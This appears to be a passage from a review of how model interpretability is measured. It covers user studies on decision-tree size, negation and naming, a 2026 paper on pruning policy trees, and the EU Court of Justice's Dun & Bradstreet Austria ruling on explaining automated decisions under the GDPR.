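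How far down the tree people had to go for the answer best predicted how long they took and how difficult they found the task. Piltaver and colleagues therefore propose a measure that gives more weight to the paths most cases take. For a tree of yes-or-no questions, the measure equals twice the average number of questions per case, so the loan tree scores 4. The measure's correlation with the ratings was 0.94, slightly below that of the number of leaves.

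None of these counts include two other influences, negation and naming. People were slower and less accurate when checking a statement that contained "not" than when checking a positive one, and this effect was larger than that of leaves, depth or branching. On a scale from −3 to 3, people preferred a tree with meaningful names to one with meaningless names by 1.54 on average. They preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by 1.92, which is not much more.

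Other experiments also found that size predicted mistakes poorly. In Lage and colleagues' alien experiments, longer rules and new concepts slowed people down without clearly making them less accurate. Siu and colleagues found that neither a specification's symbol count nor its nesting depth significantly predicted whether people judged it correctly. Kaufman and colleagues' faulty postconditions were all single statements, yet programmers caught some far more often than others.

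Slack and colleagues' results are a partial exception. As the number of operations rose, people took longer, and with decision trees they also made more mistakes. With weighted sums and neural networks, accuracy showed no clear trend. The researchers read these patterns from charts, and none of the 15 statistical tests they report covers the number of operations.

The result for trees is still plausible, because some paths were long and every question is another chance to make a mistake. Someone who answers each question correctly 97% of the time will answer five in a row correctly 86% of the time, but ten in a row only 74% of the time.

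### Cutting a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32

*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) shows both the appeal and the limits of measuring interpretability by size. The paper turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree with up to 1,024 leaves and then prunes it. Its most successful method runs the policy, counts how often each part of the tree is used, and removes the least-used parts, keeping a cut only if the policy's score stays high enough. If a batch of cuts fails, the method splits the batch in half and tries again to keep the harmless cuts.

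In a moon-landing game, cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered the average score from 237 to 206. In a pole-balancing task, one step cut the tree from eight leaves to six without reducing performance.

Ringer and Tokic report "consistent interpretability improvements" from pruning trees. But they measure interpretability by the number of leaves, so removing leaves improves it by definition. They acknowledge that user studies are still necessary, and that people might find a larger tree more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are easier to understand.

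Pruning can also remove information a reader would want. Ringer and Tokic note that some rarely used parts of a tree are crucial to its score, so they check the score after each cut. Pruning could still remove a branch that prevents one crash in a thousand landings, because losing it would barely change the average score.

### When a count is enough

A measure of size can show, without testing people, that a model is too large to interpret. For example, nobody can read a tree with 1,024 leaves quickly. People in Slack and colleagues' study sometimes spent over 30 minutes working through a neural network, and they could not reliably follow the largest ones, which took more than 100 operations. But a small size doesn't guarantee that people will understand a model, because a short model can still mislead them.

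Counts are also useful for comparing two versions of the same model. If two trees use the same facts and wording and always give the same answer, the one with fewer questions per case will usually be quicker to use. Comparing different formats by count is riskier. The students who compared a nine-line rule list with a 31-node tree did at least as well with the tree.

The best argument for these measures is that nobody could test 40,000 policies on people. A program can use size to choose a few candidates for researchers to test. Size also gives some indication of how easily a computer can check a model. Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed to verify properties of a neural network rose steeply with the network's size.

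A more ambitious substitute is to simulate the reader, as CoXAM does for the wine and mushroom experiments. But a simulation can replace tests on people only if it also works for new people and new tasks. Language models could also stand in for people, but in Hong and Roth's test a model's predictions often differed from people's.

### A formula is not an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what that information must include.

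A mobile phone operator refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, and the score it disclosed suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by a Vienna court concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, among other things, the data it had used, the mathematical formula, and the value it had given her for each factor.

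The Court of Justice held that a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the system, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The purpose is to let people challenge the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

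The ruling doesn't exclude short rules, since the Court objected only to complex formulas. But the words "actually applied" would be a problem for a bank if it explained its neural network with a surrogate tree that gave the wrong reasons.

The Court suggested that the judges in Vienna could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. The bank could tell its refused applicant, who earns 50,000, "You would have got the loan with a guarantor, or without the missed payment. A higher income would have made no difference." This explanation is shorter than the loan tree and more useful to the applicant.

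The Court required explanations to be intelligible but did not say that anyone must test them on people, so national courts will have to judge for themselves whether an explanation is intelligible. That may be harder than it seems, since people in Xuan and colleagues' experiment often misread explanations much like the one the Court suggested.
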